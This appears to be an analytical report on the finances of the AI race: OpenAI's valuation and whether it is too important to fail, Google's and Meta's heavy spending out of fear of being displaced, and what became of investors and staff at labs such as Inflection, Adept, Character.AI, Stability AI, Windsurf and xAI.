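| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not reported |
| Nvidia | $100 billion | Down 2.9% |
| AMD | $90 billion | Down 4% |
| Amazon | $38 billion | Not reported |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion | Down 8% |

Of these companies, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had the smallest contract and the largest fall in its share price. It is much smaller than the others and has few other sources of revenue if AI demand weakens. Some companies further along the supply chain fell more. Applied Optoelectronics, which makes optical parts for data centres, lost 13%, according to 鲍, in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, had already fallen in June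 on a rumour that OpenAI would delay its listing (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

All this happened because two groups had counted the same sales differently. An actual default would be far worse. But the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell only 0.5% that day, and it had opened lower before the news came out. Investors were treating OpenAI as a serious problem for its suppliers but a minor one for everyone else.

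### Is OpenAI too important to fail?

Governments rescue banks because a failing bank can wipe out people's savings and bring down the payments system, and because depositors at other banks may panic and withdraw their money too. OpenAI holds no deposits, and its customers can switch to Anthropic or Google fairly easily. If they all switched in the same week, the move would be disruptive because rivals are also short of computing power, but those rivals could rent the data centres that OpenAI had stopped using.

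Altman and Sacks both relied on this argument, which works well if a single lab loses to its competitors but less well if investors lose faith in all the labs at once. Google and Meta could carry on because they have income from other businesses, but Anthropic might not be able to. The customers and data centres would then go to a few giant companies. OpenAI's founders had started it partly to keep one of them, Google, from controlling the technology.

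In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that investors were quite likely to lose faith in the two companies. A frontier model is expensive to train and out of date within months, so a lab has little time to earn back the cost. The best models perform similarly, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

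Schneier and Sanders would split each failed lab in two. The part that develops models and products would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centres would become a regulated utility, like a water or power company, and might be locally owned. The public could then insist on open models, properly licensed training data and no advertising. The country would also save money and energy, because labs would no longer train ever larger rival models just to impress investors.

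One weakness in their argument is that if free models are nearly as good as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic sell, the public would lose little when those labs closed and would have little reason to buy the companies. Schneier and Sanders answer that the labs' engineers keep producing innovations and that a great many people would miss the products. But the engineers can work elsewhere, and the products would disappear only if nobody thought them worth running. One reader made this objection in a comment on the essay on Schneier's blog, writing that if the companies fail, "someone will buy the pieces".

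Their case is stronger when the likely buyer is Google or when there is no buyer. Public ownership would also remove one reason to race, since a national laboratory cannot go bankrupt by losing customers. But the government would still fear China, and might push a public laboratory harder than shareholders push a private one.

Investors have not rejected the labs so far. A few weeks before Anthropic's listing, the research firm New Constructs called it the most ridiculous IPO of 2026 and put the company's value at about $150 billion, according to 鲍. Investors then bought the shares at ten times that valuation. Some politicians are more worried about the labs succeeding than about them failing. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June that a public fund receive half the shares of the big AI companies (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*).

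### What OpenAI's staff stand to lose

OpenAI pays its staff largely in shares. The Wall Street Journal put average stock pay at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than any large technology start-up had paid before. Staff can sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In one such sale in October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

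Anyone who kept their shares has depended on the next funding round ever since. Suppose an employee held on to $1 million worth. The February round valued the company at $730 billion before the new money came in, which made the shares worth about $1.46 million. At the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI wanted in September they would have been worth about $2.4 million. The cut to $1.25 trillion brought that down to roughly $2.14 million, so the employee lost about $260,000 that had never existed outside a negotiation. (These sums ignore any other new shares, which would make each one worth slightly less.)

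The same arithmetic applies to losses if OpenAI falls behind, and ordinary shareholders may lose proportionally more if the company's value falls far enough. Investors put $137 billion into the company between February and mid-November 2026. OpenAI has not published the terms of those investments, but if the investors have the usual right to get their money back first, a forced sale for $137 billion, still one of the largest takeovers in history, would leave ordinary shareholders with nothing.

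Anthropic's listing adds to the pressure on OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) predicted in June that the first of the two to go public would more easily get chips, data centres and talent. A researcher choosing between them can now check Anthropic's share price daily, but OpenAI's shares will have no public price until at least 2027.

The kind of public rescue that Schneier and Sanders propose would not save these shares. They say that staff would sacrifice "hypothetical billions in equity" and move to civil service pay, and that anyone who dislikes the terms can leave. An OpenAI researcher with most of their savings in the company would lose about as much money in a nationalization as in a bankruptcy, though they could keep a job after nationalization.

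## Google and Meta: fear of displacement in profitable companies

OpenAI and Anthropic fear falling behind partly because they need investors to keep funding them. Google does not depend on investors in this way. Its parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also pays for its AI largely out of advertising income. Neither company would go bankrupt soon if its AI were second-rate, but both have spent enormous sums on AI because they fear that somebody else's will replace the products that earn their profits.

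### How a chatbot threatens search advertising

Google charges most search advertisers when someone clicks on an ad. Its profit from search therefore depends on how many searches people make, how often they click, what advertisers pay per click and what each answer costs to produce.

Chatbots can damage this business in several ways. People may ask ChatGPT instead of Google. If Google keeps them by answering their questions directly, they have less reason to click on anything. An AI answer also takes more computing power than a list of links. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, though he expected the cost to fall quickly.

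In an invented example, 1,000 searches lead to 40 ad clicks at $1 each and cost $5 to answer, so Google makes a profit of $35. If a tenth of the searches move to a chatbot, Google is left with 900 searches and 36 clicks, and its profit falls to $31.50. It then adds AI answers to stop more people leaving. These cut the clicks per search by a quarter and double the cost of each answer, so Google earns $27, spends $9 and keeps $18, just over half its original profit.

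Most of that damage comes from the answers Google itself added. University of Washington professor Chirag Shah said in Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) that Google is "cannibalizing its own product" because otherwise "somebody else will".

### From code red to recovery

When ChatGPT came out in 2022, Google already had an unreleased chatbot of its own, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff the company must move "more conservatively than a small startup", because wrong answers could do more harm to its reputation than to a startup's.

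That caution did not last long. On 21 December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to respond to ChatGPT. Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself, though others at the company might have used the phrase in emails.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, and the company lost roughly $100 billion in market value. Investors probably reacted so strongly because Microsoft had demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the day before, and the error made Google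 look unprepared.

More hurried releases followed. Bloomberg News reported that employees who tested Bard before its public launch in March had called it "a pathological liar", and that one had asked Google not to release it. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. That May its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, suggested putting glue on pizza. These episodes embarrassed Google but did little harm to its search business. They show that fear of displacement led Google, among other things, to release products some of its own staff thought were not ready.

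Search revenue kept growing, but investors stayed nervous. In May 2025, Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in court that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time. Alphabet's shares dropped more than 7%. Google replied that total searches were still rising, including those from Apple devices. In *Long Google*, Loeber thought the danger was overrated. Alphabet's shares then traded at 19 times annual earnings per share, against a ten-year average of 28, which Loeber took as a sign that investors expected profits to collapse. A return to the average would have raised the share price by almost half without any growth in profits.

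By November 2025 the mood had changed. *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* (Bergen and Purnell, 2025) reports that Google had released Gemini 3, Anthropic had agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips, and Alphabet had gained nearly $1 trillion in market value since mid-October. It also reports that a US court had declined to break up Google for monopolizing search, partly because of the perceived threat from AI companies. ChatGPT may therefore have helped Google avoid a breakup that would have hurt it more than competition from ChatGPT had.

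Leading AI executives privately said Google was the American rival they feared most, according to Axios' *Google, the sleeping AI giant, awakens*. Within weeks, OpenAI declared its own code red.

The table shows Google at each of these stages. User numbers are monthly figures for the Gemini app, which replaced Bard. Revenue is for the latest quarter Alphabet had reported, with the change from a year earlier.

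| Stage | Alphabet share price | Chatbot users | Search revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, after the Bard error | About $99 | Not yet public | $42.6 billion (down 2%) |
| May 2025, after Cue's testimony | About $151 | 400 million | $50.7 billion (up 10%) |
| Late November 2025 | About $320 | 650 million | $56.6 billion (up 15%) |
| 29 October 2026 | $283.82 | 1 billion | $63.3 billion (up 12%) |

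### The fall of October 2026

The last row includes Alphabet's worst day as a public company. Its shares fell 12.64% on 29 October 2026, the day after it reported third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Its market value dropped from $3.97 trillion to $3.46 trillion, according to Haberler's *Google'ın kendi yapay zekası arama gelirlerini vurdu* (2026). This loss was about five times the loss over Bard, but an investor who bought on the day of the Bard error still had nearly three times their money.

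Search revenue had grown 17% in the second quarter, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), so 12% was a slowdown. Google also disclosed that searches in AI Mode, its chatbot-style version of search, bring in less money than ordinary searches, as Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) reports.

Google's results seem to show AI affecting ad clicks rather than the number of searches. Pichai said searches were growing faster than at any time in the past five years. But *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on ads rose only 8% from a year earlier, compared with 11% over the first nine months of 2026. Advertisers paid 4% more per click, and the two increases together account for the 12% growth in revenue. If searches are speeding up while clicks slow down, people probably click less often once they have an AI answer. The click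 figures also cover Gmail, Maps and Google's app store, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

Investors had other reasons to sell. Alphabet spent more on equipment in the quarter than its business generated in cash, and *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reports that spending will "increase significantly" again in 2027. Tom Davenport of Babson College called the fall in the stock an overreaction and told Marketplace that Google had always been good at finding ways to make money from new technology.

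AI is also helping Google's other businesses. Revenue from Google Cloud, which rents computing power and sells AI to companies, doubled to $30.7 billion, an increase more than twice as large in dollars as that in search revenue. Rijo puts Alphabet's purchase commitments at $924.4 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's total obligations. But Alphabet takes in that much revenue in less than two years, while Anthropic would need about thirteen years at its third-quarter rate.

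### Larry Page and bankruptcy

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, supposedly said that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. People like to repeat the remark because Alphabet is unlikely to go bankrupt.

The remark is public because of Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management. He said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* in August 2024 that Page had "evidently" said it inside Google many times. Baker repeated the story at an event in autumn 2025. In a16z's transcript, *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, he says Page "apparently said internally" that he was "happy to go bankrupt rather than lose this race".

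Baker did not say who had heard Page or when, and no recording, memo or first-hand account appears to be public. Later retellings left out this uncertainty. On 1 December 2025, the Czech newspaper *Hospodářské noviny* presented the sentence as a direct quotation, according to the summary in Ground News' *The People Who Benefit Most From the Technological Revolution Are Its Users* (2025).

If Page did say it, the remark matters because he and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes, though he no longer runs the company. It is still weak evidence of what Alphabet would do, and the company's spending is better evidence. Investment in equipment and buildings in 2026 was on course to exceed $180 billion, six times as much as in 2022, according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war*. For most of that time Google could pay for this from its profits,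 so Page did not have to choose between bankruptcy and losing.

### Meta after Llama 4

Google had a specific business to defend, but Meta's fear is less direct, since people do not open Instagram for answers to questions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has long resented depending on Apple, whose phones carry Meta's apps. When Apple let iPhone users block tracking in 2021, Meta estimated that it would lose about $10 billion in revenue the following year. If people end up doing most things through an AI assistant, the company that owns it could have similar power over Meta.

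Until 2025 Meta's answer was Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed many developers. Meta had advertised a high place on LMArena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two responses, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version ranked far lower. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the team had fudged its results "a little bit" by using different models for different tests. Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

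Zuckerberg responded by building a new team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, who became head of Meta Superintelligence Labs. The arrangement somewhat resembled a licence-and-hire deal. Meta also offered some researchers packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. It told investors that pay, particularly for AI talent, would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

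Shareholders did not seem to mind that Llama 4 was weak. The Star's *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year* (2025) reports that by late October 2025, six months after the model's release, Meta's shares had risen 28% since the start of the year. Then Zuckerberg announced that spending would grow even faster in 2026, and the shares fell 11% in a day, though they stayed above their January level. A large one-off tax charge, which did not affect the underlying business, added to investors' pessimism.

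Meta's spending led to the launch of Muse Wonder a year later, in October 2026. Zuckerberg called it "our first frontier model" when Meta published its quarterly results (Meta, 2026). Quarterly revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, and the shares rose more than 5% in late trading (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Operating profit fell 37%, mostly because of a $10 billion charge for a legal settlement over harm to teenagers.

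Meta's cash flow shows the cost of catching up more clearly. The company spent $34.9 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. What Gerut calls free cash flow, the money left after such spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Meta plans to raise cash by selling a new class of non-voting shares, which would also protect Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

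Meta's revenue had also grown 26% in the third quarter of 2025, when Llama 4 was its best model. A year and a half without a frontier model therefore did no visible damage to its sales, partly because AI also improves Meta's ad targeting, which does not require a chatbot as good as OpenAI's. Zuckerberg fears that a rival's assistant will come between Meta and its users, but that loss might take much longer to appear.

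### Two possible errors

Pichai gave investors the best-known justification for this spending in July 2024, when he said the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. He argued that being behind at the frontier would do more harm than building too much, because Google could use the extra equipment elsewhere in the company and it would last for years.

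Zuckerberg made a similar argument on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, he argued, the company would be out of position for the most important technology in history. Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reports that he told analysts the next month, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting." Any spare capacity could improve Meta's existing business or go to other buyers, according to Briefly's *Meta's higher spending in pursuit of AI payoff shakes investors* (2025).

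Both men are comparing the cost of building data centres nobody needs with the cost of lacking them when demand arrives. Which cost is greater depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. Suppose a company is considering spending another $100 billion on computing power. If demand is weak, it can recover $60 billion by using or selling the surplus, so it loses $40 billion. If demand is strong, the investment pays for itself, but without it the company loses customers worth $20 billion a year in profit to a rival until it catches up.

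| How long the rival stays ahead | Cost of building too little | Chance of strong demand needed to justify building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $20 billion | 67% |
| 2 years | $40 billion | 50% |
| 5 years | $100 billion | 29% |
| 10 years | $200 billion | 17% |

If a lead lasts ten years, the company should build even when it thinks demand will probably disappoint, but with a one-year lead it should build only when it is fairly confident of demand.

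Google's history suggests that leads in model quality don't last long. It was behind at the end of 2022 and ahead by some measures three years later. By May 2026 many people thought Anthropic had taken the lead, while executives at all three companies increasingly described them as neck and neck, according to Axios. Leads in users seem to last longer. In late 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Gemini had 650 million monthly users. Google spent heavily throughout, so its recovery shows that a rich company can catch up, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if Google had saved the money. Recursive self-improvement could make future leads last longer than past ones.

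The value of spare capacity is just as uncertain. Buildings and power connections last for decades, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. According to Briefly's *Meta earnings recap*, Zuckerberg said that in the worst case Meta would bear the depreciation on capacity it had built early, but he expected the company to grow into it. If several companies overbuild because they accept the same argument, though, they will all try to sell their surplus at once. In the example, if the company could recover $20 billion instead of $60 billion, the chance of strong demand would have to be at least 44% for a five-year lead to justify building.

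The argument is also stronger for Google and Meta than for the labs they compete with. A mistake that costs Google a year's profit could bankrupt Anthropic, and Zuckerberg has drawn a similar contrast between Meta and the independent labs. The people who decide also do not bear the whole loss. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so shareholders who think he is overspending can sell their shares but cannot outvote him.

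### More than one winner

Baker said that Google and perhaps Meta see AI as "existential" and think they have to win. Pichai described the competition differently in May 2025, when the podcaster David Friedberg asked him about OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Microsoft. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won't be just one winner* (Lake, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I think all of us are going to do well in this scenario." He expected AI to create more opportunities than all earlier technologies combined, and thought some of the biggest winners might be companies that did not exist yet.

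Pichai had a reason to describe the competition generously. A judge was then deciding what to do about Google's search monopoly, and strong rivals would weaken the case for breaking up the company. But his prediction has held up so far. Since then, Google's search and cloud revenue and Meta's advertising have grown, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached valuations above $1 trillion.

If several companies can do well, a company loses much less by coming second than talk of a race implies, and the case for spending whatever it takes is weaker. Pichai may still think that a company has to stay near the front. In May 2026 he said that a few labs were at the frontier, "and then there's a big gap". A company that believed both of his statements would not need to beat its rivals, but it would fear falling far behind them. It could safely slow down a little on its own, or a lot if the others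 did too.

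## Labs that did fall behind: what happened to staff, investors and products

Google and Meta could keep competing after a year or two behind, but smaller labs could not, and several have already dropped out. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI lost their leading researchers to Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024. Stability AI nearly ran out of money the same year, and Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. None of the five went bankrupt. Many of their investors got their money back and their best researchers soon had new jobs, but other staff did not always do so well.

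### Three labs that gave up their researchers

Inflection made Pi, a chatbot meant to be a friendly companion rather than an office assistant. The company raised $1.5 billion in less than two years, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. In June 2023 investors valued it at $4 billion. In March 2024 it released a model that it said nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its 70 staff (Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024)).

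Inflection's model was not far behind. But Pi had only about a million daily users, and the company had found no good way to earn money from them. To keep up with OpenAI, it would have had to continue raising billions of dollars.

Microsoft paid about $650 million, or more than $9 million for each of Inflection's employees. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* divides this into $620 million for a licence to the technology and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft had little interest in Inflection's products. According to Fortune (2024), a spokesperson said the payment was needed to make the investors whole and prevent lawsuits.

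Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, report that some investors got back 1.5 times what they put in. The $650 million licensing fee was less than half of what Inflection had raised, so the fee alone could not have paid every investor at that rate. Microsoft was one of the main investors, and it also hired the researchers.

Adept wanted to build AI agents that could do office work, and eventually to build general intelligence. It raised $414 million and reached a $1 billion valuation. In June 2024, Amazon hired its founders and most of its researchers. Adept said that pursuing both goals would have meant spending "significant attention on fundraising" for its models instead of on its product (AWSInsider, 2024).

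Albergotti (2024) reports in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* that Adept's investors roughly recovered their money, and that the company kept about $25 million and a third of its employees. Merely breaking even is a poor result for venture capitalists, who need a few large gains to make up for many failures. Staff with shares probably did worse. If Adept repaid investors before ordinary shareholders, as is usual, a sum that only just covered the investors would have left nothing for those staff.

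Character.AI offered chatbots that imitated fictional characters, and millions of people signed up. Investors put in $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in 2023, but by the following summer larger rivals had begun to compete for its business, according to Huang of The Information. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired the company's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

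*Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. Only 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees went to Google with the founders, so Google paid about $84 million for each person it hired. Most of the money was probably for Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. He made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, according to Shibu, a reporter at Entrepreneur.

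The staff who stayed at Character.AI reportedly received cash for the shares they had already earned, and would receive more as they earned the rest. The company also used some of Google's money to buy out its investors and gave ownership of the company to its employees, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*.

Character.AI stopped training its own models and built its chatbots on open models such as Meta's Llama. A year later it was discussing a sale, or new funding at a valuation above $1 billion (Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau, in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*). Apparently, the company could still be worth as much without its founders or its own frontier model as it had been with both.

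### How a licence-and-hire deal works

All three deals followed roughly the same steps:

1. The larger company offers jobs to the founders and the researchers it wants.
2. It pays the lab for a licence to its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the lab can go on using the technology and license it to others.
3. The lab passes most of the fee to its shareholders, as a dividend or by buying their shares.
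4. The lab carries on with the remaining staff and money, usually with more modest plans.

The larger company buys no shares in the smaller one, so it can argue that competition regulators don't need to approve the deal. Regulators have not entirely accepted this. The US Federal Trade Commission sent Amazon questions about Adept and investigated the Inflection deal. Britain's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but cleared it.

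Albergotti thinks the explanation is more innocent. Amazon wanted Adept's people and had no use for its models or its sales business. It could have just hired them, but founders who walk out on their investors may struggle to raise money for their next company. A licence fee lets them leave on good terms with those investors.

This also explains why other staff can do badly. The larger company needs the founders to accept its offer, and the founders need their investors to be satisfied, but the deal doesn't require the agreement of a recently hired engineer.

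Windsurf is the clearest example, although it made a coding tool and was never a frontier lab. In 2025 it agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for $3 billion. The sale fell through, partly because Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's technology through its agreement with OpenAI (*Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*). On 11 July Google announced that it had hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and a group of researchers. Google paid $2.4 billion. About half reportedly went to investors and half to pay packages for the roughly 40 people it hired.

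Windsurf had about 250 employees, and most had expected money from the sale to OpenAI. Those who had joined in the year before Google's deal received nothing from it, according to *More details emerge on how Windsurf’s VCs and founders got paid*. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer would have paid staff for their vested shares and might have let the rest vest sooner.

Carta's *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* points out that many employees probably held options rather than shares. Only shareholders receive a dividend. Staff must first earn their options, which is called vesting, and then pay to turn them into shares. Many agreements speed up vesting when a company is acquired, but a licence is not formally an acquisition.

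Suppose a start-up's shares are worth $12 each, and it pays out most of a licence fee as a dividend of $10 a share. An early engineer with 20,000 shares receives $200,000. A colleague has vested options to buy 20,000 shares at $4 each, but has not exercised them because that would have cost $80,000. These options were worth $160,000 before the deal. The dividend reduces the value of each share to $2, so nobody would pay $4 for one. Someone who joined eight months ago has no vested options, because staff usually have to stay a year before any vest. The board could fix this by paying option holders as well, but the deal does not require it to.

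Three days after Google's announcement, the start-up Cognition agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf. Cognition promised every employee a share of the proceeds, waived the one-year wait before stock begins to vest, and sped up vesting for work already done, according to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*. Public anger over Google's deal may have made Cognition more generous.

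Cognition had treated Windsurf's staff generously when it bought the company, but about three weeks later it laid off 30 of them and offered the other 200 or so nine months' salary to leave. Those who stayed could expect to spend six days a week in the office and work more than 80 hours a week. The offer was good by most standards, but few of these people had chosen to work for Cognition.

Staff may do better in later deals of this kind. In December 2025 the chip company Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a smaller chip designer. Nvidia reportedly took on about 90% of Groq's employees, paid cash for their vested shares and exchanged their unvested shares for Nvidia stock.

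### Stability AI and its unpaid bills

No company paid a large fee to hire Stability AI's researchers. The London company became famous in 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, and raised $101 million that autumn at a valuation of $1 billion. But giving away its best product made it hard to earn money. By October 2023 it had $4 million in the bank and expected sales of $11 million for the year, according to Androguider's *Stability AI Lands a Lifeline from Sean Parker, Greycroft* (2024). Its cloud computing cost $99 million a year, and wages and other expenses another $53 million, so it was spending about $14 for every dollar of sales.

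*Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) describes how two of Stability AI's main investors, Coatue and Lightspeed, fell out with its founder, Emad Mostaque. Lightspeed urged the company to sell (CCStartup). Mostaque left in March 2024 under pressure from investors, and several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left around the same time.

In June a group including Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put in about $80 million and effectively took over. They also persuaded the company's suppliers to forgive about $100 million of its debt and release it from $300 million of future obligations (Complete Music Update, 2024). Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, writing in The Information, expected the rescue to shrink some earlier investors' stakes. Coatue and Lightspeed both joined it, according to the research firm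 Sacra, so they had to put in more money to protect their existing stakes.

The cloud companies had reason to forgive Stability AI's $100 million debt and cancel $300 million of its future orders. Cancelling the orders may have cost them very little, because AI companies were short of computing power in 2024 and they could probably rent the capacity to somebody else. The debt was a real loss, but they might not have recovered much of it anyway, because Stability AI had little they could seize in a bankruptcy.

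Stability AI's new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, said in December 2024 that the company had no debt and that business was growing by triple-digit percentages, but he would not disclose its revenue (Fortune (2024)). In August 2026 the company announced new funding from the entertainment industry and named Universal Music and the video game company Electronic Arts among its partners. It now makes tools for creative professionals.

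The researchers who left did even better. Robin Rombach, a co-inventor of Stable Diffusion, founded Black Forest Labs with several former colleagues in 2024. By December 2025 investors valued the company at $3.25 billion, more than three times Stability AI's highest valuation.

### xAI and the merger with SpaceX

xAI was far larger than the other four. Musk founded it in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and in 2025 it bought his social network, X, in exchange for shares. In January 2026 it raised $20 billion, including $2 billion from Tesla, Musk's car company (Fortune (2026)). Few labs have ever raised so much at once, but xAI also spent money very quickly. xAI and X together lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its own share sale.

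Weeks after that funding round, Musk merged xAI into SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt, little revenue and well-funded rivals. The merger still valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion (Bloomberg, *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026).

Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. Staff could instead take $75.46 in cash for each vested share, which was the same value at the agreement's SpaceX share price. Unvested shares became SpaceX shares with the same vesting schedule. These terms were much better than Windsurf's, because even new hires kept their stakes.

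Those who chose SpaceX shares had to wait to sell them. SpaceX went public in June, but existing shareholders could start selling some of their shares only after its second-quarter results in August (Fortune (2026)).

xAI's lenders got their money too. In March SpaceX borrowed $20 billion and used it to repay loans to xAI and X, including xAI notes that carried 12.5% interest. The new loan costs at most 1.75 percentage points more than a standard market rate. Lenders charged so much less because SpaceX's satellite internet business is profitable.

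SpaceX's other shareholders took on the risk, giving up a fifth of the combined company for a business that was losing billions. Including xAI and X, SpaceX lost $2.6 billion in 2025; without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. These shareholders may still gain if the AI business succeeds. Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid, and a lab without such an owner could not count on a similar rescue.

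The merger did not put xAI back at the frontier. In August 2026, just after SpaceX bought the coding-tool company Cursor for $60 billion, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" (Pearl 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). Half of xAI's twelve founders had already left by mid-February. In November SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

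But xAI owned computing power that its rivals needed. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and $1.6 billion of that came from renting out computing power (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Anthropic is one of the customers. The business still lost $1.26 billion, but it would have lost far more if its data centres had stood idle. A lab that falls behind in research can still earn money from its chips, as long as a lab ahead of it needs more computing power.

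### Other labs that left the frontier

Some labs have given up on frontier models without selling off any of their business. In China, 01.AI reached a valuation of over $1 billion within months of its founding in 2023. In early 2025 its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said it would stop training the very largest models. Some of its staff moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and the company began selling business products built on another Chinese lab's models. Its rival Baichuan turned to medical AI.

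Germany's Aleph Alpha had made a similar choice in 2024, turning from general language models to helping companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said having a European language model was not enough to make a business. He may have been right, but the decision left Europe with one fewer company trying to match the American labs. That matters more to a government worried about its national lead than to Aleph Alpha's customers, who can use whichever model is best.

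No frontier lab appears to have gone through formal bankruptcy by early December 2026. The best-known AI company to become insolvent was Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed London start-up that helped businesses make apps and did not train frontier models. It failed in May 2025 after overstating its sales, which has little to do with falling behind in research.

### Who lost what

The table includes Windsurf for comparison.

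| Company | Investors | Leading researchers | Other staff | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Some got 1.5 times their money | Joined Microsoft | Most joined Microsoft | Pi continued, but the company turned to large businesses |
| Adept | Roughly got their money back | Joined Amazon | About a third stayed | Could still use its agents |
| Character.AI | Got 2.5 times the previous share price | Joined Google | Got cash and part-ownership | Kept their chatbots, which ran on other companies' models |
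| Stability AI | Earlier stakes probably shrank | Left, some to found a more valuable company | Some lost their jobs | Kept the products, some of which now cost money |
| xAI | Got SpaceX shares | Half the founders had left by the time of the merger or soon after | Got cash or shares, though SpaceX later laid some off | Kept Grok |
| Windsurf | Made a large profit | Joined Google | Recent hires got nothing until Cognition stepped in, and many then faced layoffs or buyouts | Kept the coding tool under a new owner |

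Customers lost very little. None of these companies switched off its main product, and anyone who disliked the changes could move to a rival. Investors usually got their money back but often made little profit.

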